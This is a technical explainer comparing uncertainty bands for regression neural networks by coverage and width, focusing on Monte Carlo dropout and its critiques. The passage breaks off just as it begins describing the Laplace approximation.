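# Comparing uncertainty estimates for neural networks by coverage and width: Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation

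## Uncertainty bands, coverage and width

A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more numbers rather than a category. People use these networks to forecast electricity demand, estimate the strength of a concrete mix or predict the air pressure on a car body. An uncertainty band adds a lower and an upper bound to each prediction, and the true value is meant to lie between them. There are many ways to compute the bounds. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off and measures the spread of its predictions. The Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights and estimates how far they could move before the fit to the data became noticeably worse. To compare such methods, researchers usually test the bands on data held back from training and measure their coverage, which is how often they contain the true value, and their width.

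### What the network outputs and what a band adds

Standard networks give a single forecast with no built-in measure of uncertainty, as Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*. Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, treats this forecast as an estimate of the mean of all the values that could occur at that input. For example, houses with roughly the same floor area and district sell for different sums, and a network trained on these inputs to minimise squared error estimates their average price. That estimate doesn't show how much prices vary within the district, or whether the training data included similar houses.

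A band is a range, from a lower bound $L(x)$ to an upper bound $U(x)$, meant to contain the true value at input $x$. Many bands are symmetric around the prediction $\hat f(x)$ and have the form $\hat f(x) \pm b(x)$, where the half-width $b(x)$ may change from input to input. A band also has a target coverage (or nominal level), the share of true values that the bands are supposed to contain. With a target of 90%, about nine true values in ten should fall inside and about one in ten outside. A 90% band that never misses over a long test is too wide for its label, and one that misses a third of the time is too narrow. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, call the first case under-confident and the second over-confident.

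*Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page from a Penn State statistics course, fits a straight line to real data to predict skin cancer mortality from latitude. For a single location at 40 degrees north, the prediction is 150 deaths per 10 million people, and the 95% band runs from about 111 to 189, a half-width of 39.

A band labelled 95% or 68% may not contain that share of new values, so its coverage has to be tested. Heskes trained 25 networks on 50 synthetic data points and built bands with a target of 68%. On 1,000 new test points, bands that included the networks' own uncertainty and estimated the noise from held-out points contained 65% of the values. Simpler bands that ignored this uncertainty and estimated the noise from errors on the training points contained 58%, mainly because those errors underestimate the noise.

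### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can differ from an observation for two quite different reasons. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, start from the usual model of the data,

$$y_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i,$$

where $f$ is the true function, which nobody knows, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Subtract the prediction from both sides and the error comes apart:

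$$y_i - \hat f(x_i) = \big[f(x_i) - \hat f(x_i)\big] + \epsilon_i.$$

The last term is the noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, which is the scatter of the observations around the true function. More training data does not reduce it. The bracket is the network's error in estimating that function, and our uncertainty about the size of this error is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model would reduce. Sluijterman and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty further, since training may fail to find the best function the network could represent, and that function may also differ from the true one.

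Where the line runs between the two depends partly on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random for any model that ignores how the die left the hand and predictable, in principle, for a model that tracks its motion in enough detail. House prices work the same way: the state of the roof is noise to a network that never receives it, and becomes something to learn as soon as somebody adds it to the inputs. (Radioactive decay is different. As far as standard quantum mechanics goes, no richer model removes that randomness.)

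Bayesian methods treat the network's weights $\theta$ as uncertain after training on the data $\mathcal D$. The variance of a new observation $y_*$ at input $x_*$ is then a sum of two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal D) = \underbrace{\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y_* \mid x_*, \theta)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb E[y_* \mid x_*, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

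The first part is the noise variance, averaged over the plausible weights. The second is how much the predicted mean varies with the weights. Monte Carlo dropout gets its spread from varying the network, so, as Schweizer and colleagues note, the spread mainly captures the second, epistemic part.

### Function bands and observation bands

There are two kinds of band, and it matters which kind a method produces. A function band is meant to contain the true function value $f(x)$, while an observation band is meant to contain a noisy observation $y$ at $x$. Statisticians call them a confidence interval and a prediction interval. The error against an observation is the error against the function plus noise, so at the same target coverage the observation band is wider and encloses the function band. In linear regression, according to Penn State, the standard error for a new response has one more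 term, the mean squared error, than the standard error for the fitted mean. Similarly, in a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution for the function value at every input, the variance for an observation is $\sigma_*^2 + \sigma^2$, where $\sigma_*^2$ is the variance for the function and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance.

Now suppose someone tests a function band against noisy observations. Coverage comes out low even when the band is exactly right. To see how low, let the network's error about the function be normal with standard deviation $s$, and the noise normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A correct 90% function band has half-width $1.645\,s$. An observation lies further from the prediction, with standard deviation $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$, so the share of observations inside the band is

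$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645\,s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $s = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 1$ this is about 25%. Collect more training data, so that $s$ falls to 0.05, and it drops to about 7%. The network has improved, the band is still correct, and the test makes it look worse. (For $s = 0.2$, an observation band of half-width 1.68 would catch the intended 90%.)

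A function band should be tested by comparing it with $f$, but real data sets do not contain $f$. Sluijterman and colleagues define the ideal measure as the fraction of true function values inside the band. They note that nobody can calculate it on the standard benchmarks.

Even when $f$ is known, testing a single trained model may tell us little about a procedure's coverage. Their example is a line through the origin, $f(x) = ax$, with a correct 95% procedure for the slope $a$. The resulting band is a wedge that contains the true function everywhere if it contains the true slope, and otherwise misses it everywhere except at the origin. Coverage on a test set is therefore 100% or 0%, and the 95% appears only over many repetitions with fresh training data. This is the most extreme case, and they expect the dependence between errors at different inputs to be weaker in general. But the errors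 of a function band still tend to cluster, because the same uncertain weights produce all the predictions.

Much work on networks for physics avoids the noise problem because the data come from a simulator. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies neural operators, networks that take a whole field as input, such as the permeability of a porous material at every point, and output the solution of a physical equation as another field. They learn from a numerical solver that is effectively deterministic, so the noise is negligible and nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic.

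If the noise in the calculation above shrinks to 0.02 while $s$ stays at 0.2, the 90% observation band is only half a percent wider than the function band, and the function band contains 89.8% of the outputs. The two bands are then nearly the same, so a function band can be used directly in the coverage test. However, the solver makes small errors from its finite grid and from stopping its iterations early, which Song and colleagues do not model. The test also treats the solver's answer as the truth, though it may differ from what a wind tunnel would measure.

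### Coverage and width as formulas

Take $n$ test points with true values $y_i$. The empirical coverage is the share of them that the bands contain,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb 1\big[L(x_i) \le y_i \le U(x_i)\big],$$

where $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The miss rate is one minus the coverage. For a symmetric band the condition is simply that the absolute error is no larger than the half-width $b(x_i)$. The bandwidth is the average half-width,

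$$\text{bandwidth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U(x_i) - L(x_i)}{2}.$$

Coverage and width go by several names. Many papers, such as *Energy Score-Guided Neural Gaussian Mixture Model for Predictive Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), use PICP (prediction interval coverage probability) for coverage and MPIW (mean prediction interval width) for width. Song and colleagues use "coverage rate" and "average bandwidth". MPIW averages the full width $U - L$, while average bandwidth averages the half-width, so the MPIW of the same bands is twice their average bandwidth.

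*Prediction Intervals* (2020) also mentions that if the computed bounds cross, so that the lower one is above the upper one, the width at that point is negative and makes the average width misleadingly small.

Widths carry the units of the target, so a width in millimetres and a width in euros have no common scale until someone normalises them. One way is to divide by the standard deviation of the targets. This happens automatically when researchers standardise the data first and report the widths on that scale, where a half-width of 0.5 is half a standard deviation. Standardised training data does not guarantee standardised results, though. In a popular benchmark procedure that Sluijterman and colleagues describe, which covers ten data sets from Boston house prices to the release years of songs, researchers standardise the data for training but return to the original units before they calculate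 their scores. The other way is to divide by the range:

$$\text{NMPIW} = \frac{\text{MPIW}}{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}.$$

The range depends only on the largest and smallest values, so a single outlier widens it and makes every band on that data set look narrow. The standard deviation seems the safer choice for data with outliers.

When an output contains many numbers, measuring coverage requires a rule for what counts as one prediction. For a field on a grid, Song and colleagues count each grid point as a prediction. They then either compute the coverage for each case and average the results, or pool the points from all cases. The two methods give the same figure if every case has the same number of points. Otherwise, cases with finer grids get more weight in the pooled figure.

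A field may also have several channels, such as pressure and velocity. One can report coverage per channel, or count a location as covered only if all its channels are. The second rule is much stricter. If four channels each have 90% coverage and their misses are independent, only about 66% of locations (0.9⁴) count as covered. In a test on unfamiliar car shapes, one version of Song and colleagues' method covered 96.1% of locations for pressure and 99.1% for velocity, but 95.1% with all channels required.

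Pooling widths over channels also lets one channel dominate the result. In the same test, the normalised bandwidth was 68.2 for pressure, 0.86 for velocity and 17.7 overall. The overall figure is a plain average over one pressure channel and three velocity components, so pressure contributes about 96% of it. Halving every velocity band would lower the overall figure by less than 2%.

### Ten invented predictions

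Suppose a network predicts how far a steel beam bends under load, and a simulator supplies the true value for ten test beams. One method gives narrow bands, another gives wide ones, and both have a target coverage of 90%. The figures are invented and in millimetres.

| Beam | Prediction | Truth | Error | Narrow half-width | Inside? | Wide half-width | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0 | 41.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | yes | 12 | yes |
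| 2 | 38.5 | 40.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | no | 14 | yes |
| 3 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 11 | yes |
| 4 | 47.2 | 50.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | no | 16 | yes |
| 5 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | yes | 12 | yes |
| 6 | 35.9 | 33.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 | no | 13 | yes |
| 7 | 52.4 | 53.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | yes | 12 | yes |
| 8 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 5.1 | 2.0 | no | 18 | yes |
| 9 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | no | 13 | yes |
| 10 | 49.6 | 50.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 | no | 14 | yes |

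The narrow bands contain four of the ten true values, so their coverage is 40% and their miss rate is 60%. Their half-widths add up to 11.0 mm, and dividing by ten gives a bandwidth of 1.1 mm. The wide bands contain all ten values and have a bandwidth of 13.5 mm.

Judged by width alone, the narrow set would be chosen even though its bands miss the true values for most of the beams, while coverage alone would favour the wide set. The normalised width shows how uninformative the wide bands are. The true values run from 33.5 to 60.8 mm, a range of 27.3 mm, and the wide bands have an average full width of 27.0 mm, so their NMPIW is 0.99. An engineer could quote "between 33.5 and 60.8 mm" for every beam without using the network and do about as well. Coverage alone has this problem in general, because, as *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024) notes, a very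 wide interval can always enclose its target.

The difference between the two sets is also mostly a matter of scale. Multiply every narrow half-width by 2.4 and every wide one by 0.2, and each set covers exactly nine beams, with bandwidths of 2.64 and 2.70 mm. (That is cheating, since it picks the multipliers after seeing the errors; an honest adjustment needs separate data.)

Ten points are also far too few to estimate coverage reliably. If misses are independent, a band with a true coverage of 90% would contain all ten values about 35% of the time. With 1,000 independent points, the standard error of the coverage estimate is about one percentage point.

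Real results can resemble the wide column. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports Monte Carlo dropout bands for a network that imitates crash simulations of a bumper beam. The bands extend two standard deviations either side of the prediction, which corresponds to a target coverage of about 95% for a normal distribution. At one chosen point of the beam, they contained the simulator's value at 100% of the time steps in all five held-out simulations. Their average widths ranged from 12.6 to 15.3 mm. These results suggest that the bands are wider than a 95% target requires, but five runs at a single point are limited evidence, and neighbouring time steps are hardly independent.

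### Sharpness subject to calibration

Narrowing a band tends to lower its coverage, so some researchers combine coverage and width into a single score. A simpler rule is to check coverage first and then compare widths among the methods that reach the target. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, argue that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration means that the forecasts agree statistically with what happens, so a band is calibrated when its coverage matches its target. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a band is its narrowness, and it can be measured without observing any outcomes. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) applies the same rule to neural networks, treating the method with smaller intervals as preferable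 when two methods both reach the target.

Gneiting and colleagues use a simulation of 10,000 rounds to show why the second step is necessary. Each round draws a state of the world from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is that state plus noise, also of variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows the state. The climatological forecaster ignores it and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster knows the state but distorts the forecast with a random shift. Hamill's forecaster, named after the meteorologist who devised the example, randomly assigns each round to one of three students, all of whom make flawed forecasts.

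| Forecaster | Coverage, target 90% | Average full width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The forecasters have almost the same coverage, but the one who ignores the state of the world gives intervals 41% wider than the ideal ones.

How much the rule achieves depends on whether "calibration" means marginal or conditional coverage. Marginal coverage is averaged over all inputs, while conditional coverage is coverage at a given input or within a given group of inputs. An ordinary test set measures marginal coverage. Haußmann and colleagues describe conditional coverage as a much stronger requirement that typically cannot be met without further assumptions.

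Comparing forecasts by average coverage and sharpness can rank flawed forecasts above those of an ideal forecaster, who knows the true distribution. Gneiting and colleagues construct forecasts for two situations, one volatile and one calm, that are too narrow in the first and too wide in the second. The errors cancel, so coverage is correct on average at every target level. The total variance of these forecasts is also smaller than that of the ideal forecaster, so they would rank higher if variance were the measure of sharpness.

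## How Monte Carlo dropout produces a band, and what sets its width

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At every training step, it sets the outputs of a random selection of the network's units to zero, so that no unit comes to depend on particular others. Dropout is normally used only in training, and the network then predicts with all its units active and its weights scaled down to compensate. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time.

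### The algorithm

Let $r$ be the dropout rate, the probability that a unit is off in a given pass. (Notation varies. Gal and Ghahramani write $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, and some later papers write $p$ for the probability of dropping one.) The method has four steps:

1. Train the network with dropout at rate $r$ and with weight decay $\lambda$, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
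2. For a new input, run the network $T$ times, with a fresh random selection of units off each time, and record the outputs $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_T$.
3. Use their mean $\bar y$ as the prediction and their variance $s^2$ as the measure of epistemic uncertainty.
4. For an observation band, add a noise variance $1/\tau$.

The two bands are then

$$\bar y \pm z\,s \quad\text{(function)}, \qquad \bar y \pm z\sqrt{s^2 + 1/\tau} \quad\text{(observation)},$$

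with $z = 1.645$ for a target of 90% if the outputs are roughly normal. They need not be. Gal and Ghahramani expect the distribution of outputs to have many peaks, and say that the mean and variance give only a glimpse of it.

Monte Carlo dropout is popular in large part because a network that already uses dropout needs no retraining, and the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

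### The variational reading

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a distribution over the weights before seeing any data, and updates it to a posterior using the data. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a deep network, so variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the member $q$ closest to the posterior, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

In Gal and Ghahramani's family, the weights leading out of a unit either have their trained values, with probability $1-r$, or are all zero, with probability $r$. Finding the best member means minimising

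$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

where $\omega$ stands for all the weights, $p(\omega)$ is the prior, and $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and outputs. The first term measures how badly the network fits the data when units are off at random. Estimating it with one random selection per data point gives ordinary dropout training. The second term keeps $q$ near the prior, and after some approximation it turns into weight decay. On this reading, anyone who has trained a network with dropout has already fitted an approximate posterior, and each pass at prediction time is a draw from it. The posterior in question belongs to a deep Gaussian process, which stacks several Gaussian processes so that the output of one is the input of the next.

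Matching the two objectives term by term also fixes the noise:

$$\tau = \frac{(1-r)\,l^2}{2N\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{2N\lambda}{(1-r)\,l^2}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training points and $l$ is the prior length-scale; a larger $l$ means a prior that expects smaller weights and smoother functions. The formula does not use the residuals. With $r = 0.1$, $l = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and 1,000 training points, the noise variance is 0.22. With 10,000 points and the same settings, it is 2.2, even though the noise in the data has not changed. The formula only makes sense if whoever trains the network lowers the weight decay as the number of training points grows.

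In their own benchmark, Gal and Ghahramani used the formula in reverse, to compute the weight decay. They chose the $\tau$ that gave the best likelihood on validation data and set $l$ to 0.01 for most data sets. The noise part of the band is therefore a tuned constant, the same at every input, while dropout itself produces the epistemic part, $s$.

### One weight

A network with a single weight, $\hat y = wx$, shows what determines $s$. In this example, the true function is $y = 2x$, every training input is 1 or −1, the dropout rate is 0.1, and there is no weight decay.

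On a tenth of the passes the weight is off and the error has size 2. On the others it has size $|2 - w|$. Training therefore minimises

$$0.9\,(2-w)^2 + 0.1 \times 2^2,$$

which is smallest at $w = 2$. At prediction time a pass returns a slope of 2 with probability 0.9 and a slope of 0 with probability 0.1. The mean slope is 1.8 and the standard deviation is $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$. (Most software divides the surviving outputs by 0.9, in which case the stored weight is 1.8 and the passes still return 2 and 0.)

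The standard deviation in this calculation is 0.6 whether there are ten data points or ten million, even though the data have no noise and a single point would be enough to find the slope exactly. The 90% function band at $x = 1$ runs from 0.81 to 2.79 for any amount of data, and it always contains the true value.

The standard deviation of the predictions depends strongly on the dropout rate, the weight and the input. At a rate of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the mean is 1.98; at 0.5, both are 1.0. The standard deviation is $w\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, so a true slope of 20 would make it 6. It is 3 at $x = 5$ and 0 at $x = 0$.

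Running more passes changes none of this and only estimates the same 0.6 more precisely. Too few passes can still do harm. With ten, there is a 35% chance that the weight is on every time, which gives a band of zero width. (A large network averages over many units in each pass, so ten passes go further there.)

When observations are noisy, a band can have nearly the right coverage even though its center and width are wrong. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1, the band includes the correct noise variance, and there are enough data to estimate the slope precisely. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the prediction at $x = 1$ is 1.0 when the true mean is 2.0, and the 90% observation band has a half-width of 2.33. The band still contains about 91% of the observations because its extra width offsets the bias. A 90% band centered on the true mean would have a half-width of 1.645.

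### From one weight to many

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, work out the same sum for $K$ equal weights that together have to produce an average target $\bar y_{\text{target}}$. The variance of the output is

$$\frac{K\,r(1-r)\,\bar y_{\text{target}}^{\,2}}{\big(K(1-r)+r\big)^2}.$$

With $K = 1$, $r = 0.1$ and a target of 2, the variance is 0.36, the square of the 0.6 above. With 100 weights instead of one, the standard deviation falls to 0.067 and the bias nearly disappears. The band is a ninth as wide with the same dropout rate and data, only because the network is bigger.

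In a test with 500 weights and 3,200 training values averaging 10, the formula predicted a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2. The measured variance was 0.058 when the data had a standard deviation of 1 and 0.076 when it was 10. At a rate of 0.5, the formula predicted 0.199, and the measured values were 0.214 and 0.249. The tenfold increase in the data's standard deviation raised the measured variance by at most about a third, while raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 more than tripled it.

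In a real network the last layer adds up the outputs $h_k(x)$ of many hidden units. If dropout acts only on those units, the variance of the prediction is

$$r(1-r)\sum_k w_k^2\,h_k(x)^2.$$

So the band's width can vary from input to input, and the band is wide where the individual contributions to the sum are large. The positions of the training data affect the width only through the trained weights, so the band need not widen as $x$ moves away from the data.

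Verdoja and Kyrki saw two consequences in small non-linear networks trained on 32,000 samples. First, the band's width grew in proportion to the predicted value, which they think had already spoiled the uncertainty estimates in one of their robotics projects. They suggest using dropout only in the inner layers when outputs vary widely. Second, when a network with a constant term in its last layer was trained on a noisy but flat function, all its weights went to zero, the constant alone gave the prediction, and the band disappeared.

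That second result shows that training can work around the masks. It may explain a finding by Gal and Ghahramani that seems to contradict the formulas. They trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and with tanh units, dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave almost indistinguishable uncertainty. They took this as a sign that the networks had converged to the Gaussian process behind the theory. A simpler possibility is that the weights adjusted until the two spreads happened to agree. The spread did depend on the rate in Verdoja and Kyrki's networks.

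### Osband's objection

To represent epistemic uncertainty, the spread has to shrink as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in a 2016 workshop paper that it does not shrink at a fixed dropout rate, and Verdoja and Kyrki correct and extend that paper. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) state the objection as a lemma that copying every training point any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Training minimises an average over the data, and the copies don't change that average, so the weights and the spread stay the same. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", as real data sets rarely grow by copying. But a learning agent that can't tell whether it has seen something once or a thousand times has no good way to decide when to stop exploring.

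An earlier paper, *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), complained that the dropout band was too narrow. On twenty noisy points, the band shrank to almost nothing wherever there were data. The paper suggested that a large network trained to convergence may pass through every point, including outliers, whichever units are dropped. The two complaints are compatible because the band's width depends on the dropout rate, the weights and the size of the network, so it will be too large in some cases and too small in others.

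The lemma holds the weight decay $\lambda$ fixed, but in Gal and Ghahramani's formula $\lambda$ falls as $N$ rises. In the one-weight example, this makes the band widen as data are added. With $l$ and $\tau$ both set to 1, the trained weight becomes $2N/(N+1)$ and the spread becomes $0.6N/(N+1)$, which rises from 0.30 at one data point towards 0.6, whereas the exact posterior for the same prior and noise has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$, which goes to zero.

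### Tuning the rate, or learning it

The method's defenders reply that the dropout rate should not be held fixed. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 thesis, treats the rate as another parameter to optimize under the variational objective. For linear regression, it proves that the optimal rate goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity, so the approximate posterior concentrates on a single point, as it should.

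How fast it closes in is another matter. Putting the one-weight example into the thesis's objective gives a best rate of

$$r^* = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2N^2/(N+1)}}$$

when the least-squares slope is 2. The resulting standard deviations of the slope are:

| Data points | Exact posterior | Dropout, rate fixed at 0.1 | Dropout, rate learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
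| 9 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.0005 |
| 99 | 0.10 | 0.59 | practically 0 |

When the dropout rate is fixed, the spread changes in the wrong direction. Learning the rate corrects the direction, but the spread then shrinks much too fast. Dropout can represent only two slopes, the fitted one and zero. Nine data points are enough to make zero extremely implausible, so the best rate is about one in ten million. At that rate, the spread no longer reflects any doubt about whether the slope might be 1.8 or 2.2. In a related footnote, Osband and colleagues grant that learning the rate improves the approximation in the limit, but note that this doesn't guarantee how quickly it converges or how close it comes to exact inference.

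Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, call the fixed dropout rate a "degeneracy" because a network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and weights near zero do not fit the data. Their method learns a rate for each layer by gradient descent. A unit that is either on or off gives no gradient with respect to the rate, so they replace the on/off value with a random value between 0 and 1 that is usually close to 0 or 1. One term in the objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger networks, but its influence relative to the fit to the data shrinks as the data set grows.

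They tested this on the line $y = 2x + 8$ with noise of standard deviation 1, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With 10 data points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000, the rates fell to between 0.2 and 0.4, the epistemic spread also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. This answers Osband's objection in its original form, because the band now depends on the amount of data. But a rate of 0.2 to 0.4 is not close to zero, even after 10,000 observations of a straight line, and the rate is clearly not the same quantity as the spread.

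The objective also doesn't always pick a good dropout rate. In one experiment in the thesis, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective than no dropout but worse on test data, at one of three assumed noise levels. One explanation the thesis considers is that the dropout rate may be part of the model itself, so changing it changes the model as well as the quality of the approximation.

A more common approach, which also takes less computation, is to try several rates and keep the one that does best on validation data. Other methods leave training unchanged and adjust the rates at prediction time. *Rate-In* (2024) sets them according to how much information dropout destroys inside the network. On synthetic data, its bands were narrower and steadier than those from a constant rate of 0.10, and its final rates did not depend on the starting rates. They did depend on the permitted loss of information,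 which the user has to choose instead of the dropout rate.

### Is it Bayesian?

Researchers dispute whether $q$ approximates a posterior in any useful sense. Hron and colleagues argued in *Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes* (2018) that the variational objective is ill-defined. Dropout puts all its probability on two values of a weight, zero and the trained value, whereas a posterior with a smooth density gives zero probability to any single value. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore infinite, so there is nothing to minimise. They also examined a variant that multiplies units by Gaussian noise, and found that its prior does not integrate to one and can leave the true posterior undefined.

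The first difficulty already appears in Gal's thesis. The derivation there replaces each isolated value with a very narrow normal distribution, and a constant in the objective grows without bound as these distributions get narrower. One fix in the thesis is to use a prior over only the finitely many numbers that a computer can represent. The fix doesn't change the gradients for the weights, so ordinary dropout training is unaffected, but it matters when using the objective to compare models or choose a length-scale.

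Le Folgoc and colleagues went further in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021). On problems where the exact posterior has a formula, they found that dropout gives the true model zero probability. They also conclude that dropout changes the Bayesian model, and that the many peaks in its predictions come from the method's design, not the true posterior. The one-weight network illustrates both points. If noise in the data makes the fitted slope 1.97, the passes return only 1.97 and 0. They never return the true slope of 2, and the peak at 0 is a product of dropout.

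The band can still be useful, but its derivation doesn't guarantee that the width is right, so the derivation is not a reason to trust the width before testing it.

### Where there are no data

A band for epistemic uncertainty should be widest where there is no training data. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether Monte Carlo dropout behaves this way on curves made of a sine wave plus a random quadratic. They drew 15, 50 or 150 training points from inputs between −1.3 and 1.3, excluding the gap between −0.5 and 0.5, and added noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15. They compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior by a slow but more accurate simulation method.

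All three methods fitted the curve better with more data. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network gave narrow bands near the data and wider ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, and in places it was narrower in the gap than among the data. A second test used a surface with a hole in the middle of the training region. The dropout network had 10,000 training points and the Gaussian process had 500, so that both fitted the region with data about equally well. The dropout network's variance was still constant across the surface, even though its errors inside the hole were large.

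This is unsurprising given the earlier sum over hidden units, since the units' outputs change gradually across a gap and the sum has no term for distance from the training data. Foong and colleagues (2019), in *Pathologies of Factorised Gaussian and MC Dropout Posteriors in Bayesian Neural Networks*, also show that for shallow networks, in some simple cases, no dropout distribution can match the exact uncertainty, so a better choice of dropout rate would not help.

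Djupskås and colleagues recovered the expected shape by training the dropout network several times from different random starting weights and pooling the predictions. The networks' predictions were similar near the data but differed in the gap, so the pooled band widened there. Most of that shape comes from the repeated training, which Monte Carlo dropout was meant to avoid.

Djupskås and colleagues used small networks. Gal's thesis advises using large ones because they can fit the data in more ways, which makes their predictions vary more at points far from it. Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide networks had four or five layers of 1,024 units. Their band widened beyond the end of the data with ReLU units, whose outputs can grow without limit, but stayed bounded with tanh units, whose outputs level off. In the newer experiment by Djupskås and colleagues, the dropout band got wider when the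 noise rose from 0.05 to 0.2, which doesn't fit the linear analysis. Perhaps a small network ends up with larger weights when it fits noisier points. Djupskås and colleagues say that more experiments are needed before anyone rejects the method outright.

### A rate of 0.00006

If theory does not supply the right dropout rate, one can choose it by coverage. Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) do this in *Complete Multi-Band Structural Characterization for 10 Million Galaxies in the Hyper Suprime-Cam*. For a catalogue of nearly ten million galaxies, they use a network to estimate each galaxy's size, its brightness, and the share of its light that comes from the central bulge. For every image, the network outputs a normal distribution over the three quantities, which represents the noise, and 500 dropout passes add the epistemic uncertainty.

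They trained networks with dropout rates from 0.001 down to 0.00001 and measured coverage on validation galaxies against targets of 68.27%, 95.45% and 99.73%. High rates gave too much coverage and very low ones too little. For each of six combinations of distance and colour filter, they kept the rate whose coverage came closest to the targets. The chosen rates ran from 0.0004 down to 0.00006.

Coverage on the validation galaxies is then no evidence for the method, as it was the thing they tuned. Sarkar and colleagues therefore report it on separate test galaxies. Averaged over the three quantities, the 68% bands contained between 72.1% and 74.6% of the values, the 95% bands between 94.6% and 96.9%, and the 99.7% bands between 98.2% and 99.1%. That is good agreement, though the inner bands are slightly too wide and the outermost slightly too narrow, and no single rate can correct both. For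 one quantity in one group the 68% band reached 86.9%. (The "true" values here come from a conventional program that fits light profiles to the images, so the test measures agreement with that program.)

At a dropout rate of 0.00006, a layer of 1,000 units has all of them on in about 94% of passes. Nearly every pass therefore uses the same network, so it is difficult to see the passes as draws from a posterior over networks. Much of the width presumably comes from the noise that the network predicts for each image, and the dropout rate only fine-tunes it. Matching the overall coverage by tuning the rate does not show that the epistemic part is right, since a large noise estimate and a small dropout spread can add up to the same total as a small noise estimate and a large spread.

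The dropout rate also doesn't measure uncertainty on its own. Gal and colleagues' learned rates for a straight line were thousands of times higher than the rate for these galaxies, although the line was not the harder problem. A rate can be interpreted only together with the size of the network, its weights, the layers where dropout is applied and the noise model. Two studies that both use a dropout rate of 0.1 may therefore have bands of very different widths, and a comparison that uses a single conventional rate tests that rate as much as the method.

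## How a Laplace approximation produces a band, and what sets its width

Dropout gets its spread from random masks, while the Laplace approximation gets it from the fit to the data. It treats a weight as uncertain if a large change to that weight would hardly worsen the fit. David MacKay applied this idea to neural networks in 1992, and *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) traces present-day formulas back to that work. The method came back into use after Ritter and colleagues (2018) made it practical for large networks, Immer and colleagues (2021) improved its predictions by linearising the network, and Daxberger and colleagues (2021) published a software library for it.

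### From trained weights to a band

Near its peak, the logarithm of a smooth posterior looks like an upside-down parabola, and a distribution whose logarithm is such a parabola is a normal distribution. The Laplace approximation uses that normal distribution in place of the posterior:

1. Train the network in the usual way, by minimising
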